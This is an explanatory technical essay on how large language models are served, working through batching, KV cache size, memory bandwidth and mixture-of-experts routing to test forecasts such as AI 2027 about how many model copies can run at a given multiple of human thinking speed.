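# Serial speed versus number of parallel copies when serving large language models

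## How a language model is served, and what counts as a copy

A company that runs a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, can use a given set of chips to write many streams of text slowly or fewer streams fast. This tradeoff matters for forecasts of what AI companies will soon do with their own systems. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a narrative forecast, describes a company that runs 200,000 copies of its best model and gets from them the work of 50,000 top programmers sped up thirtyfold. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to that scenario, projects about a million copies at fifty times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. The number of copies and their speed depend on the same chips, so each forecast is credible only if the chips can deliver both at once.

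### One token at a time

Language models read and write tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. To write one token, the chips run the text so far through all of the model's layers. Engineers call this a forward pass, and its result is a probability for every token that might come next. The serving software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and begins the next pass. An answer of a thousand tokens therefore takes about a thousand forward passes in a row. Extra chips can shorten each pass, but they cannot run the passes side by side, because the five-hundredth token is part of the input from which the model computes the five-hundred-and-first. (Speculative decoding, a technique for getting several tokens out of one pass, loosens this rule somewhat.)

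When the model reads a prompt, by contrast, the chips can process all of its tokens together, because the whole prompt exists before the model starts. Serving a request therefore has two phases: prefill, in which the model reads the input in parallel, and decode, in which it writes the output token by token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how long each phase takes for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. In theory, the rack needs about one millisecond to read a prompt of 8,000 tokens and about 870 milliseconds to write a reply of 1,000 tokens.

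Most of those 870 milliseconds are spent moving data. A model's weights, the billions of numbers it acquired in training, are stored in memory chips beside the processors. Every forward pass has to move them to the processors, even if it produces only one token. A chip's memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can move data, and its arithmetic capacity is the rate at which it can multiply and add. For a single stream of text, bandwidth is by far the tighter limit. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 7 billion parameters, which takes up 14 gigabytes. An Nvidia A100, an older chip that moves about 2,000 gigabytes a second, needs 7 milliseconds to read it. One stream can therefore run at no more than about 145 tokens a second, although the chip's arithmetic units could handle on the order of 10,000.

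In each pass, the chips read both the weights and the KV (key-value) cache, which holds intermediate results for the earlier tokens. The model relates every new token to all the earlier ones, and the cache saves it from recomputing the whole text each time. All texts share the same weights, but each needs its own cache, which grows with the text. The size of the cache depends heavily on the model's design. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online engineering guide *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates 6.7 gigabytes for a text of 8,192 tokens in Llama 2 13B, an older model whose weights take 26 gigabytes, so four such caches take about as much memory as the weights. Epoch AI calculates less than 0.3 gigabytes for a text of similar length in Kimi K2.6, which is a far bigger model but compresses its cache.

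### Instances, copies and the identity that links them to speed

Because the weights are the same for every text, the chips can fetch them once and apply them to many texts in the same forward pass. This is called batching. An instance is one loaded set of weights, on one chip or on a group of linked chips. A copy, here, is one stream of text that an instance is generating at a given moment. The word can mislead readers of the forecasts, because copies served by the same instance share its weights. The batch size is the number of copies that an instance advances in the same forward pass. *A2Optimizer* (Lee, Jeun and colleagues, 2026) explains that the serving software re-forms the batch at every pass, so a new request can take the place of a finished one without waiting for the others.

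Dean also counts copies this way, multiplying the number of instances by the average batch size. His million copies are a million streams of text, produced by a much smaller number of loaded models.

A worked problem in How To Scale Your Model shows how batching affects speed. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, runs on sixteen of Google's TPU v5e chips, and each copy has a context of 8,192 tokens. With a batch of 4, a forward pass takes at least 2.5 milliseconds, so each copy produces about 400 tokens a second and the whole instance about 1,600. With a batch of 256, a pass takes about 21 milliseconds, so each copy produces about 48 tokens a second and the whole instance about 12,000. The same chips therefore serve sixty-four times as many copies, each at roughly an eighth of the speed. These are best-case times, and real systems are much slower. When Epoch AI fitted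 a similar calculation to 111 benchmark runs on Nvidia chips, the fit implied that the chips reached only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth and lost a further 5 milliseconds at every step to delays that don't depend on the amount of data.

The relation between these quantities is simple enough to write down. In each pass every copy in the batch receives one token, and so, as Liang, Chung and colleagues put it in *GPU-to-Grid* (2026), the throughput of an instance in tokens per second equals its batch size divided by the time between tokens. One divided by that time is the speed per copy. A second, identical instance adds its own throughput to the total and leaves the speed of the first unchanged. Summing over all instances and rearranging gives the identity on which everything else here rests:

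number of copies = total throughput ÷ speed per copy

The identity holds for any serving system, including one that produces several tokens per pass, because it counts tokens and not passes. The throughput must include only the tokens the model writes, but benchmarks often report total tokens, which also include those it reads. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) reports a test of TileRT, software that devotes a server of eight chips to one copy at a time. On requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, that copy ran at 340 tokens a second, and the server processed 160 total tokens a second per chip. Multiplying 160 by eight and dividing by 340 gives nearly four copies, although the server was running only one.

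A second mistake, which is easier to make and leads to larger errors, is to treat total throughput as constant. Suppose a company's chips generate 300,000 tokens a second in total and each copy runs at 10 tokens a second, which makes 30,000 copies. To run every copy ten times as fast, at 100 tokens a second, the company must use smaller batches or spread each instance over more chips. Either way, the chips do less useful work for each byte they move, so total throughput falls. If it falls thirtyfold, to 10,000 tokens a second, the company can run only 100 copies, a three hundredfold drop. With a constant total, it could have run 3,000.

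The figures in the example are invented, but their proportions are close to a real measurement. In one configuration that Shan and colleagues plot, raising the speed per copy from roughly 25 to 260 tokens a second cut throughput per chip from about 5,900 to about 200 tokens a second. The company in the example loses total output as well as copies. Its hundred fast copies together write a thirtieth of the text that the slow ones did, and whether they get more done depends on the work.

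### How a latency target sets the batch

Commercial providers choose a point on this range by promising customers a certain responsiveness, which depends on two delays. The time to first token is the delay between a user submitting a request and the first piece of the reply arriving. The time per output token is the average gap between tokens after that. *ECO* (2026), a paper on saving energy in serving, defines it as the time from the first token to the end of the reply, divided by the number of tokens after the first. It is the reciprocal of the speed per copy, so 40 milliseconds per token is the same as 25 tokens a second.

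*An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) calculates the time to first token by adding the wait in the queue, the prefill and one decoding step. The system serves requests together up to a maximum batch size, and the rest wait in the queue. A waiting request does not yet count as a copy, and neither does an AI agent that has paused for a program to finish running. A company could therefore truthfully report a million agents at work while its chips were generating text for far fewer of them at any moment.

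A latency target, or service-level objective, is an upper bound on these delays. According to Lee and colleagues, one of the interactive tests in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, required a time to first token of at most 450 milliseconds and at most 40 milliseconds per token after that. Each limit applied at the 99th percentile, so at most one request in a hundred could exceed it.

Such a target fixes the largest batch that a provider may use, because every additional copy lengthens the forward pass for all the others. The sixteen-chip example makes the calculation easy to follow. At moderate batch sizes a pass lasts as long as the chips need to read 30 gigabytes of weights plus about 0.8 gigabytes of cache for each copy, and together they read about 13,000 gigabytes a second. If the provider promises 10 milliseconds per token, the chips can read 130 gigabytes in that time; the weights take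 30, and what remains is enough for about 120 copies. Under a promise of 5 milliseconds there is room for a little over 40. The provider has doubled the speed and lost two thirds of its copies. Below 2.3 milliseconds it cannot serve even one, since reading the weights alone takes that long. (Much above 120 copies the arithmetic becomes the slower part, a threshold known as the critical batch size.)

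Benchmark results for current hardware show the same pattern. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists preview results for the model DeepSeek-R1 on a rack of 72 Vera Rubin chips: 1,175,890 tokens a second under a limit of 80 milliseconds per token, and 652,750 under a limit of 15. If every copy ran exactly at the limit, the rack would serve about 94,000 copies at 12.5 tokens a second under the first limit and about 9,800 at 67 tokens a second under the second. Both counts are maximums, since a system that has to meet a limit for nearly all requests will run faster than the limit for most of them. The trade-off is still much milder than in the invented example, because raising the speed a little more than fivefold reduces throughput by a bit less than half and the number of copies by about nine tenths. The comparison is rough because the models and hardware differ,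 but there is a general reason for the gap. Raising the speed reduces throughput only a little while batches are large, and reduces it more as they shrink towards a single copy. Checking a forecast therefore requires the throughput at the particular speed the forecaster has in mind, rather than a single exchange rate between copies and speed.

Providers also set the usual speed targets for human readers, which is not the situation the forecasts describe. *Inference economics of language models*, from Epoch AI, says that 10 tokens a second, about human reading speed, was good enough a few years ago, and Lian and colleagues give 10 to 20 tokens a second as the industry's target for fluent output. An AI company that sets copies of its model to work on its own research has no readers waiting. It can let requests queue and let a long prompt briefly hold up the other copies, which a chatbot's users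 would not tolerate. Lian and colleagues measured how much this increases total output, using a mid-sized model on eight Nvidia H20 chips and a workload of AI agents with texts of about 64,000 tokens. They mainly varied the size of the pieces into which the server cuts long prompts. Small pieces keep the other copies moving but make the server read the weights more often. With no such restriction, the server produced 5,130 tokens a second, compared with 4,260 at a setting typical of commercial services and 2,050 at the strictest setting.

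That somewhat supports the forecasters, since throughput figures from public services may understate what the same chips would do for internal work. It also means that the speed in a forecast is the forecaster's assumption about what the company would choose. The company could run a great many copies at reading speed, or give up most of them to run the rest faster.

Anyone who wants to check a claim about fast copies can do it in five steps:

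1. Turn the speed multiple, such as "30 times human speed", into tokens per second for each copy.
2. Settle which model the copies run, how long their texts are, and how many chips of what kind serve them.
3. Find the total number of tokens that those chips write per second when every copy runs at the required speed.
4. Divide that total by the speed per copy, and compare the result with the number of copies in the claim.
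5. Ask whether the work gains more from the speed than it loses with the copies given up for it.

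## Turning "30 times human speed" into tokens per second

Engineers measure a copy's speed in tokens per second, while forecasters usually state it as a multiple of human speed. To compare the two, a reader has to know how many tokens per second the forecaster equates with human speed. *AI 2027* gives two such multiples. In March 2027 of its scenario, 200,000 copies of a model named Agent-3 run at 30 times human thinking speed. By September, the fictional company OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-3's successor, Agent-4, running at about 50 times human thinking speed. The scenario refers readers to Dean's supplement for the details behind both figures.

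### How fast a person thinks

Dean equates fifty times human thinking speed with 500 words per second, which implies that a person thinks at 10 words per second, or 600 a minute. At four tokens per three words, that is about 13.3 tokens per second. Dean gives no source for the rate.

The other common baseline is lower, at 380 words a minute, or about 8.4 tokens per second. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, chose it in 2023 for a forecast of what language models would be like in 2030. He put skilled readers at 250 to 350 words a minute, speakers at 120 to 200, and listeners at perhaps 400, since they can follow recordings at two or more times the normal rate of speech. For thinking, he took 380 words a minute from a psychologist named Korba. He settled on 380 because most of these figures lie between 300 and 400.

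Even the step from words to tokens is uncertain. Steinhardt used four tokens to three words because OpenAI suggested it, but he suspected that three to two, or even two to one, was closer to the truth. At two tokens per word, 380 words a minute becomes 12.7 tokens per second. (Dean's 600 words would rise too, to 20 tokens per second.)

Both baselines treat thinking as a stream of words, and psychologists have some evidence on how accurate that is. The review article *What the neurocognitive study of inner language reveals about our inner space* describes how Korba arrived at the figure in a 1990 study, which Steinhardt dates to 2016. Participants solved short verbal problems in their heads and then reported the clipped inner speech they had used, and Korba estimated how many words it contained. They then expanded the same thoughts into a full statement of how they had solved the problem.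 Measured by the length of those statements, they had been thinking at more than 4,000 words a minute. The review also covers work by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, whose participants carried a beeper, noted what was in their minds just before each beep, and went through the notes with an interviewer. On average, they were speaking inwardly in about 26% of the sampled moments, though some never did and others did nearly all the time.

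People without an inner voice still think. *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, an article in *Psychological Science*, compares 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. The first group did worse on a test of verbal working memory and had more trouble judging rhymes, but these deficits are far smaller than they would be if people could think only as fast as their inner speech. A word rate is therefore a rather loose convention for describing human thought.

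Korba's two figures differ by a factor of eleven, even though they come from the same people solving the same problems, so it is unclear which one the forecasts should use as the human baseline. Steinhardt put the expanded rate at about 4,200 words a minute, which is 93 tokens per second. With that baseline, a copy would need 2,800 tokens per second to run at thirty times human speed, roughly eight times the speed Shan and colleagues measured for a single copy on an eight-chip server.

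The figure of 4,200 words a minute comes from dividing the length of an explanation by the short time it took to have the thought, not from anyone reciting words that fast. Participants may well have added things to the explanation that had not crossed their minds. But language models mostly write out their reasoning in sentences, so their tokens resemble the explanation more than the mental shorthand. If a model needed eleven words for each one of a person's, a copy with thirty times the human token rate would get through the same reasoning less than three times as fast. Steinhardt made a milder version of this point, noting that models were verbose and that each of their words therefore accomplished less than one of a person's. He thought training could remove some of the verbosity, though perhaps not enough to match human shorthand.

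When people think in complete sentences, they seem to go at close to the speed of speech. In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions* (Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel, 2016), 20 adults made up sentences, sometimes aloud and sometimes silently, and timed themselves. The silent sentences were only slightly faster. This fits *The ConDialInt Model* (Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues, 2019), which describes inner speech as ranging from condensed thoughts that have lost their sound and even their grammar to full sentences that a person "hears" in an inner voice. Korba's 380 words belong near the condensed end. The sentence study was small and relied on self-timing, but it gives some reason to use speaking speed as a baseline for anything that thinks in full sentences.

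### The same speed under four baselines

In Steinhardt's sources, normal speech is about 160 words a minute, or 3.6 tokens per second. Typing is slower still, and a typist at 45 words a minute produces exactly one token per second. The table converts all four rates at four tokens to three words and rounds the results. Its last column divides 340 tokens per second, the speed of the copy that Shan and colleagues reported, by each baseline.

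| Human rate | Words per minute | Tokens per second | 30 times | 50 times | A copy at 340 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, Dean | 600 | 13.3 | 400 | 665 | 26 times human speed |
| Thinking, Steinhardt | 380 | 8.4 | 250 | 420 | 40 times |
| Speaking aloud | 160 | 3.6 | 110 | 180 | 96 times |
| Typing | 45 | 1 | 30 | 50 | 340 times |

With typing as the baseline, a copy needs only 30 tokens per second to run at thirty times human speed, not much more than the 25 required by a common chatbot service target. With Dean's baseline, it needs 400. The choice of baseline can also determine whether a model is faster or slower than a person. In early April 2023, Steinhardt measured GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at 370 words per minute. That was about equal to his rate for human thought and more than twice as fast as speech, but well below Dean's baseline of 600.

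Typing speed is a poor standard for a claim about thinking because it leaves out everything the typist considered but did not write down. The multiples in *AI 2027* could plausibly be based on either of the two thinking rates, and it is not obvious which. Dean's supplement projects the average speed of a copy for each quarter of 2027, rising from 230 to 430 tokens per second. By Dean's own rate, those speeds are 17 and 32 times human thinking, so even the last quarter is well below the 50 times in the supplement's summary. By Steinhardt's rate, they are 27 and 51 times, close to the 30 and 50 in the scenario, though the match may be a coincidence.

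A reader who wants to test the scenario should therefore work out what the chips can do at both 250 and 400 tokens per second, because the same chips can serve fewer than two thirds as many copies at 400 as at 250.

### From token speed to task speed

A copy that writes tokens thirty times as fast as a person thinks them will finish a task in a thirtieth of the time only if it needs the same number of tokens, and there is no reason to expect that. Models often need more. Many reason at length before they answer, and the user may see only the answer or a short summary. Each hidden token takes as long to generate as a visible one, because both come from the same decoding process. Discarded drafts and failed approaches also add to the total time.

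Suppose a programmer needs an hour to find and fix a bug. At Steinhardt's rate, an hour of thought is about 30,000 tokens. A copy running thirty times as fast, at 250 tokens per second, would write that many in two minutes. But suppose the copy writes 10,000 tokens for the fix and a note explaining it, plus 170,000 tokens of hidden reasoning in which it considers possible causes and rejects most of them. Those 180,000 tokens take 12 minutes, so the copy is only five times as fast as the programmer, even though its token rate is thirty times as high. Any time spent waiting for tests to run would add to the 12 minutes.

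The calculation is easy to generalise. When writing takes up nearly all of the copy's time,

task speedup = human time in seconds × speed per copy ÷ tokens the copy writes

In the example this is 3,600 × 250 ÷ 180,000, or 5, and the calculation doesn't use the human token rate. Under Dean's baseline, the same copy would be running at 19 times human speed, but it would still need 12 minutes. We need the baseline to interpret a forecaster's multiple, but once we know the speed per copy, the only human figure that matters is how long a person takes to do the task.

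The ratio can also favour the model. Steinhardt pointed out that models produce text, such as code or arguments with references, that people write far more slowly than they can think. If the hour's work were a routine program that the copy could write straight out in 6,000 tokens, the copy would take 24 seconds, which is 150 times as fast as the person.

The gap is even wider for reading. The prompt that Epoch AI's rack could in theory read in a millisecond contains about 6,000 words, which would take a person 20 minutes at 300 words a minute. Even if a real system took a full second, it would read 1,200 times as fast. The multiple for writing speed therefore understates the model's advantage, perhaps greatly, on tasks that mostly involve reading long documents and writing short answers.

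From Agent-3 on, the models in *AI 2027* do part of their thinking in "neuralese", an internal process that carries more information from step to step than written text can. This thinking has no word count, which makes the comparison with human words even looser. The chips still have to run one forward pass after another, and one of Dean's tables labels the speeds as forward passes per second, so 250 or 400 per second remains a reasonable test of the hardware. How much thinking happens in each pass is an open question. If it is a lot, the models might need far fewer passes for a task than a present-day model needs tokens.

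The number of tokens per task also bears on the claim in *AI 2027* that, at fifty times human thinking speed, "a year passes every week" inside the company. The claim holds for a copy that needs no more tokens than a person, and is even cautious, because a person's calendar year includes sleep and weekends. A copy running without a break for the 168 hours of a week would do 8,400 hours of a person's thinking, or more than four working years at the 2,000 hours per year that the scenario uses elsewhere. If the copy needed six times as many tokens as the person, as in the software example, it would do 1,400 hours of thinking in a week, or about 70% of a working year.

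## Choosing the batch size

A copy that writes 250 tokens a second must produce a token every 4 milliseconds, and one that writes 400 must produce a token every 2.5 milliseconds. The number of copies a set of chips can run at a given speed depends mainly on the batch size. A few figures from the chip and model specifications are enough for a rough estimate.

### Reading time and arithmetic time

Reading the weights takes as long for a hundred copies as for one, but the arithmetic takes longer with every copy in the batch. A chip can fetch the next layer's weights while it calculates with the current ones, so the two jobs overlap and the slower one sets the pace. For a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI takes the time per token to be the larger of two quantities:

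reading time = bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × batch size ÷ operations per second

The factor of 2 is there because each parameter costs a copy one multiplication and one addition.

A dense model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's datasheet lists a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second for a single H100, and 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The operations figure assumes "sparsity", a regular pattern of zeros in the weights that lets the chip skip half the work. Most models can use only half that rate, or 1,979 trillion operations a second. To generate one token for one copy of the model, the chip then needs 0.07 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 20.9 milliseconds to read the weights. A single copy therefore gets 48 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units are idle more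 than 99% of the time. A hundred copies need 7 milliseconds of arithmetic, which the chip can do while it reads the weights, so each copy still gets 48 tokens a second and the chip generates 4,800 in total.

The free places run out when the two times are equal. Setting one expression equal to the other and solving for the batch gives the critical batch size:

critical batch size = bytes per parameter × operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

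For the H100 this is 1,979 ÷ (2 × 3.35), or about 295. The number of parameters cancels out, so a small dense model and a huge one have the same critical batch on the same chip. Storing the weights at 16 bits also makes no difference, because it doubles the bytes and halves the rate of arithmetic. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates 240 for Google's TPU v5e, or 120 if the weights are stored at 8 bits and the arithmetic is done at 16, as in that guide's sixteen-chip example. In Dwarkesh Patel's filmed blackboard lecture *Reiner Pope* (2026), Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, puts the figure at around 300 for most graphics chips. It has stayed fairly stable across Nvidia's recent generations because arithmetic and bandwidth have grown together.

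Above the critical batch, each additional copy slows all the others. With 590 copies, the arithmetic takes 42 milliseconds, so each copy drops to 24 tokens a second and the chip still produces about 14,100 tokens a second, the same as with 295. A provider with that many requests is better off starting a second instance.

Each copy runs faster in a small batch because of the KV cache and the way most large models now use their parameters. If only reading the weights and doing arithmetic took time, a copy on its own would be no faster than one of 295, and everyone would run about 300 copies per instance.

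### The cost that copies do not share

*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the usual formula for the size of one copy's cache:

cache per copy = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per value

The 2 stands for the keys and the values, the two sets of numbers that a model keeps for each earlier token. A head is one of the parallel parts of the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to each other. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. Storing its keys and values at 16 bits takes 327,680 bytes per token, or 2.6 gigabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens.

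Memory therefore limits the batch size on the single H100. The chip has 80 gigabytes, of which the 8-bit weights take 70, and the remaining 10 can hold the caches of three copies. A batch of 295 would need about 770 gigabytes for its caches. Providers of large models therefore have to spread each instance over several chips, if only to fit a reasonably large batch.

The caches cost time as well as memory. For batches too small to be limited by arithmetic, the calculation is the one from the sixteen-chip example:

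time per token = (weights + batch size × cache per copy) ÷ memory bandwidth

At each step, the chips read the weights once for the whole batch but read a separate cache for each copy, so total throughput can't exceed the memory bandwidth divided by the size of one cache, however many copies there are. How To Scale Your Model works this out for Llama 2 13B on eight TPU v5e chips, with 8,192 tokens per copy. One copy gets about 200 tokens a second. With 16 copies, each gets 49, for a total of 788. With 240 copies, each would get 4, for a total of 964. Going from 16 to 240 copies would make each copy twelve times slower and raise total output by only 22%, and the chips run out of memory at around 16 copies. If the cache were a fifth of the size, 240 copies would generate about 4,500 tokens a second in total.

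Model designers have responded by shrinking the cache. Many models let groups of attention heads share keys and values. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, goes further and stores a compressed version that the model can use directly. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a cache of about 70 kilobytes per token, against 327 for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) lists 1,152 bytes per token and layer for DeepSeek-V3, which also comes to 70 kilobytes over its 61 layers. Long texts are still a problem. Erdil calculates that a text of 100,000 tokens has a 36-gigabyte cache in Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 244 gigabytes of weights, so the caches of seven copies take up more memory than the weights.

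A chip's memory could run short before its bandwidth does, but only at low speeds. An H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory once. If weights and caches fill that memory, a pass takes at least 24 milliseconds and no copy can exceed 41 tokens a second. At any higher speed the chip has no time to read everything it could hold, so extra memory would not add a single copy. Newer chips are similar. Dwarkesh Patel's guest gets about 15 milliseconds for Nvidia's Rubin generation, which would allow 67 tokens a second. At 250 or 400 tokens a second, then, the limit is bandwidth. (Models with sparse attention, which look up only part of the cache for each token, loosen this somewhat.)

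### Models that read only some of their weights

Most large open models are now mixture-of-experts models. In most of their layers, many small networks called experts replace a single large one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), such a layer in DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts, of which each token uses 8, plus one shared expert that every token uses. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

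A copy running alone therefore makes the chips read only 37 billion parameters per pass. A second copy brings its own choice of experts, most of them different, and the chips have to read those too. Erdil gives the expected share of experts that a batch requires:

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

Here b is the batch size and s is the number of experts divided by the number each token uses. For DeepSeek-V3, s is 32, so a token has a 1 in 32 chance of using any given expert, and the chance that none of the b copies uses it is (31/32)^b. One copy reads 3% of the routed experts, 32 copies read 64%, and 256 copies read practically all of them.

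The formula assumes that the router picks experts independently and with equal probability. Real routers pick some experts more often than others, so a small batch probably uses somewhat fewer experts than the formula predicts. But this imbalance also causes delays, because the chip that holds a popular expert gets more work and the others have to wait for it. DeepSeek's engineers keep duplicates of the busiest experts and revise the selection periodically, for instance every ten minutes.

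Mixture-of-experts models run faster with a small batch. They also need a much larger batch before arithmetic becomes the limit, because at large batch sizes the chips read all the parameters but calculate with only a few of them for each copy. This critical batch size grows by the ratio of total to active parameters, which is 18 for DeepSeek-V3. Pope estimates a batch of two to three thousand for DeepSeek, but he assumes that each token uses 32 of the 256 experts. According to DeepSeek's own report, each token uses 8. With that figure and the ratio of 18, his rule of thumb gives about 5,400.

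### A worked example on eight B200 chips

The full calculation uses a DGX B200, a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia lists 1,440 gigabytes of memory and 64 terabytes a second of bandwidth for the whole server, and its datasheet gives 36 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity. The model has the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3, with one byte per parameter and a 16-bit cache.

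Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or 44 million parameters. With 256 of them in each of 58 layers, the routed experts account for 654 billion parameters. The other 17 billion, which include the attention mechanism and the shared experts, are needed in every pass. So

gigabytes read per pass = 17 + 654 × share of experts read + batch size × cache per copy

The cache is 1.4 gigabytes for 20,000 tokens of text and 9.8 gigabytes for 140,000. The shorter length is a little below the 25,000 tokens Epoch AI takes as typical input for a coding agent. The longer length is the median input in AgentX, a benchmark Shan and colleagues are building from recorded coding-agent sessions.

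With 32 copies at 20,000 tokens, the chips read 64% of the experts, or 417 gigabytes, plus the fixed 17 gigabytes and 45 for the caches. Reading all 479 gigabytes takes 7.5 milliseconds at 64 terabytes a second. Each copy generates 134 tokens a second, for a total of 4,300. Loading all the weights leaves 769 gigabytes of memory, which limits the batch to 547 copies with the shorter texts or 78 with the longer ones.

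| Tokens of context | Copies | Gigabytes read per pass | Milliseconds | Tokens per second per copy, ideal | Tokens per second in total, ideal | Tokens per second per copy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 38 | 0.6 | 1,670 | 1,670 | 143 |
| 20,000 | 32 | 479 | 7.5 | 134 | 4,300 | 33 |
| 20,000 | 256 | 1,031 | 16.1 | 62 | 15,900 | 17 |
| 20,000 | 547 (memory full) | 1,440 | 22.5 | 44 | 24,300 | 12.5 |
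| 140,000 | 1 | 47 | 0.7 | 1,370 | 1,370 | 134 |
| 140,000 | 32 | 749 | 11.7 | 85 | 2,700 | 23 |
| 140,000 | 78 (memory full) | 1,383 | 21.6 | 46 | 3,600 | 13 |
| 140,000 | 256 | does not fit | – | – | – | – |

Arithmetic is never the limit here. In the fullest batch of shorter texts, multiplying by the weights takes about 1 millisecond. Attention takes about 10 more, even at 16-bit precision, which runs at half the 8-bit rate (Finn, *How fast can an LLM go?*). Together they take about half as long as reading from memory, which takes 22.5 milliseconds. Without caches, the critical batch would be about 5,100, but the server could hold that many copies only if their texts averaged 2,100 tokens.

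On an ordinary server, cutting the batch from 32 copies to one gains less speed and loses more output than in the ideal columns. There, the remaining copy becomes twelve times as fast, and the server still writes about two fifths as much text. These figures assume that all eight chips share the reading evenly, never wait for each other and reach their full rated bandwidth. The last column instead applies the corrections that Epoch AI fitted to benchmark runs, which are 30% of the rated bandwidth and a fixed 5 milliseconds per pass. With these corrections, the lone copy is only about four times as fast as each of the 32, and total output falls from roughly 1,070 to 143 tokens a second.

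At small batches, the fixed delay limits speed the most. Even if reading took no time, 5 milliseconds per pass would limit a copy to 200 tokens a second. Shan and colleagues trace such delays to the way graphics chips run a model, as a long series of small programs that each take time to start and finish. TileRT, the one-copy-per-server software they tested, compiles these into a single program that keeps running. On short prompts it reached 494 tokens a second with a model that reads about 42 gigabytes per token, while the server's bandwidth would in theory allow about 1,500. The 5-millisecond delay therefore comes from common software and is not a physical limit, but even very specialised software reached only a third of the theoretical speed.

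Sources differ somewhat on how far to trust ideal figures. A later chapter of How To Scale Your Model describes the simple bandwidth calculation as often accurate to within a factor of 1.5, though it excludes large batches and heavy communication between chips. Finn finds that most benchmark results for Llama 3 70B reach 20 to 50% of the theoretical figure. Epoch AI's uncorrected model was too optimistic by a factor of five on average, and by less at high throughput. For big models on many chips, the larger discounts seem safer.

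A test of *AI 2027* requires speeds of 250 and 400 tokens a second. In the ideal case, the server could run 13 copies at the lower speed or 7 at the higher, with 20,000 tokens of context each. With 140,000 tokens each, it could run 8 at the lower speed or 4 at the higher. With Epoch AI's corrections, it could not run even one copy at either speed. Reaching these speeds with a model this size on such a server would require better software, generating several tokens per pass, or dividing the model among more chips.

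### Epoch's rack

Epoch AI's own calculation, for a rack of 72 GB200 chips serving Kimi K2.6, uses the same method but includes the time to process the prompts. The weights take 500 gigabytes, at half a byte for each of a trillion parameters, and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second. If each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, a batch of B requests needs about 869 + 0.5B milliseconds for moving data and 1.5B milliseconds for arithmetic. The rack can process the next batch's prompts on arithmetic units that the current batch leaves idle, so the total time is again the larger of the two. The two times are equal at about 870 requests, and throughput stops rising beyond that.

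This is far below the critical batch calculated from the weights alone, which would be near 10,000 copies because Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion parameters per token, about a thirtieth of its total. Most of the difference comes from the prompts, which account for 1.0 of the 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic per request. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the crossover drops to 130 copies because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length.

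After the corrections, which also include a compute efficiency of 65%, Epoch AI's estimate for the rack falls from somewhat over 600,000 tokens a second to 400,000, with each copy producing at least 35. The short method from the B200 example gives a similar figure. At 35 tokens a second, a pass can last at most 28.6 milliseconds, of which 23.6 remain after the fixed delay. In that time the rack reads about 4,080 gigabytes at 30% of its bandwidth. After subtracting the weights, this is enough for about 12,900 caches of 0.28 gigabytes each, which gives 450,000 tokens a second. The two estimates agree partly because they use the same corrections, but their agreement suggests that the short method leaves out little of importance at this speed.

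Epoch AI's estimate amounts to about 160 copies per chip at 35 tokens a second. With the same corrections and at the same speed, the B200 server runs 29 copies with 20,000 tokens each, or fewer than four per chip. The hardware explains only a small part of this gap. If the server's model used half a byte per parameter, an 8-bit cache and texts of 8,500 tokens, as in Epoch AI's calculation, the server could run about 390 copies, or 49 per chip, ignoring the work of reading prompts. The rest of the gap comes largely from the rack's 72 chips sharing a single set of weights. Assuming shorter texts and lower numerical precision can therefore raise the estimated number of copies more than tenfold on the same chips at the same speed.

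### Keeping the batch full

All of these counts assume that a copy is ready for every place in the batch at every pass. Early serving software fell well short of that because it held each batch together until the longest reply was finished. A timeline by AI Engineer credits Orca, a 2022 system, with continuous batching, the now usual practice of re-forming the batch at every pass. Pope compares it to a train that departs every 20 milliseconds whether or not it is full. A request that just misses one departure waits up to 20 milliseconds for the next and gets its token 20 milliseconds after that. The wait is far longer if the batch is full, because each request keeps its place for its whole reply, and a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 20 seconds at that pace.

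The server also has to read the prompts of new requests while other copies are writing. Finn describes how vLLM, a widely used serving program, does this. Each pass has a token budget. Copies that are already writing take one token each, and pieces of waiting prompts fill the rest. With 64 copies writing and a critical batch of 295, each pass can process about 231 prompt tokens using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be wasted. Splitting a prompt does add some work, because the program has to read the cache of all earlier pieces when it processes each new one. If it cuts an 8,192-token prompt into pieces of 1,024, it reads the cache of the first piece seven more times.

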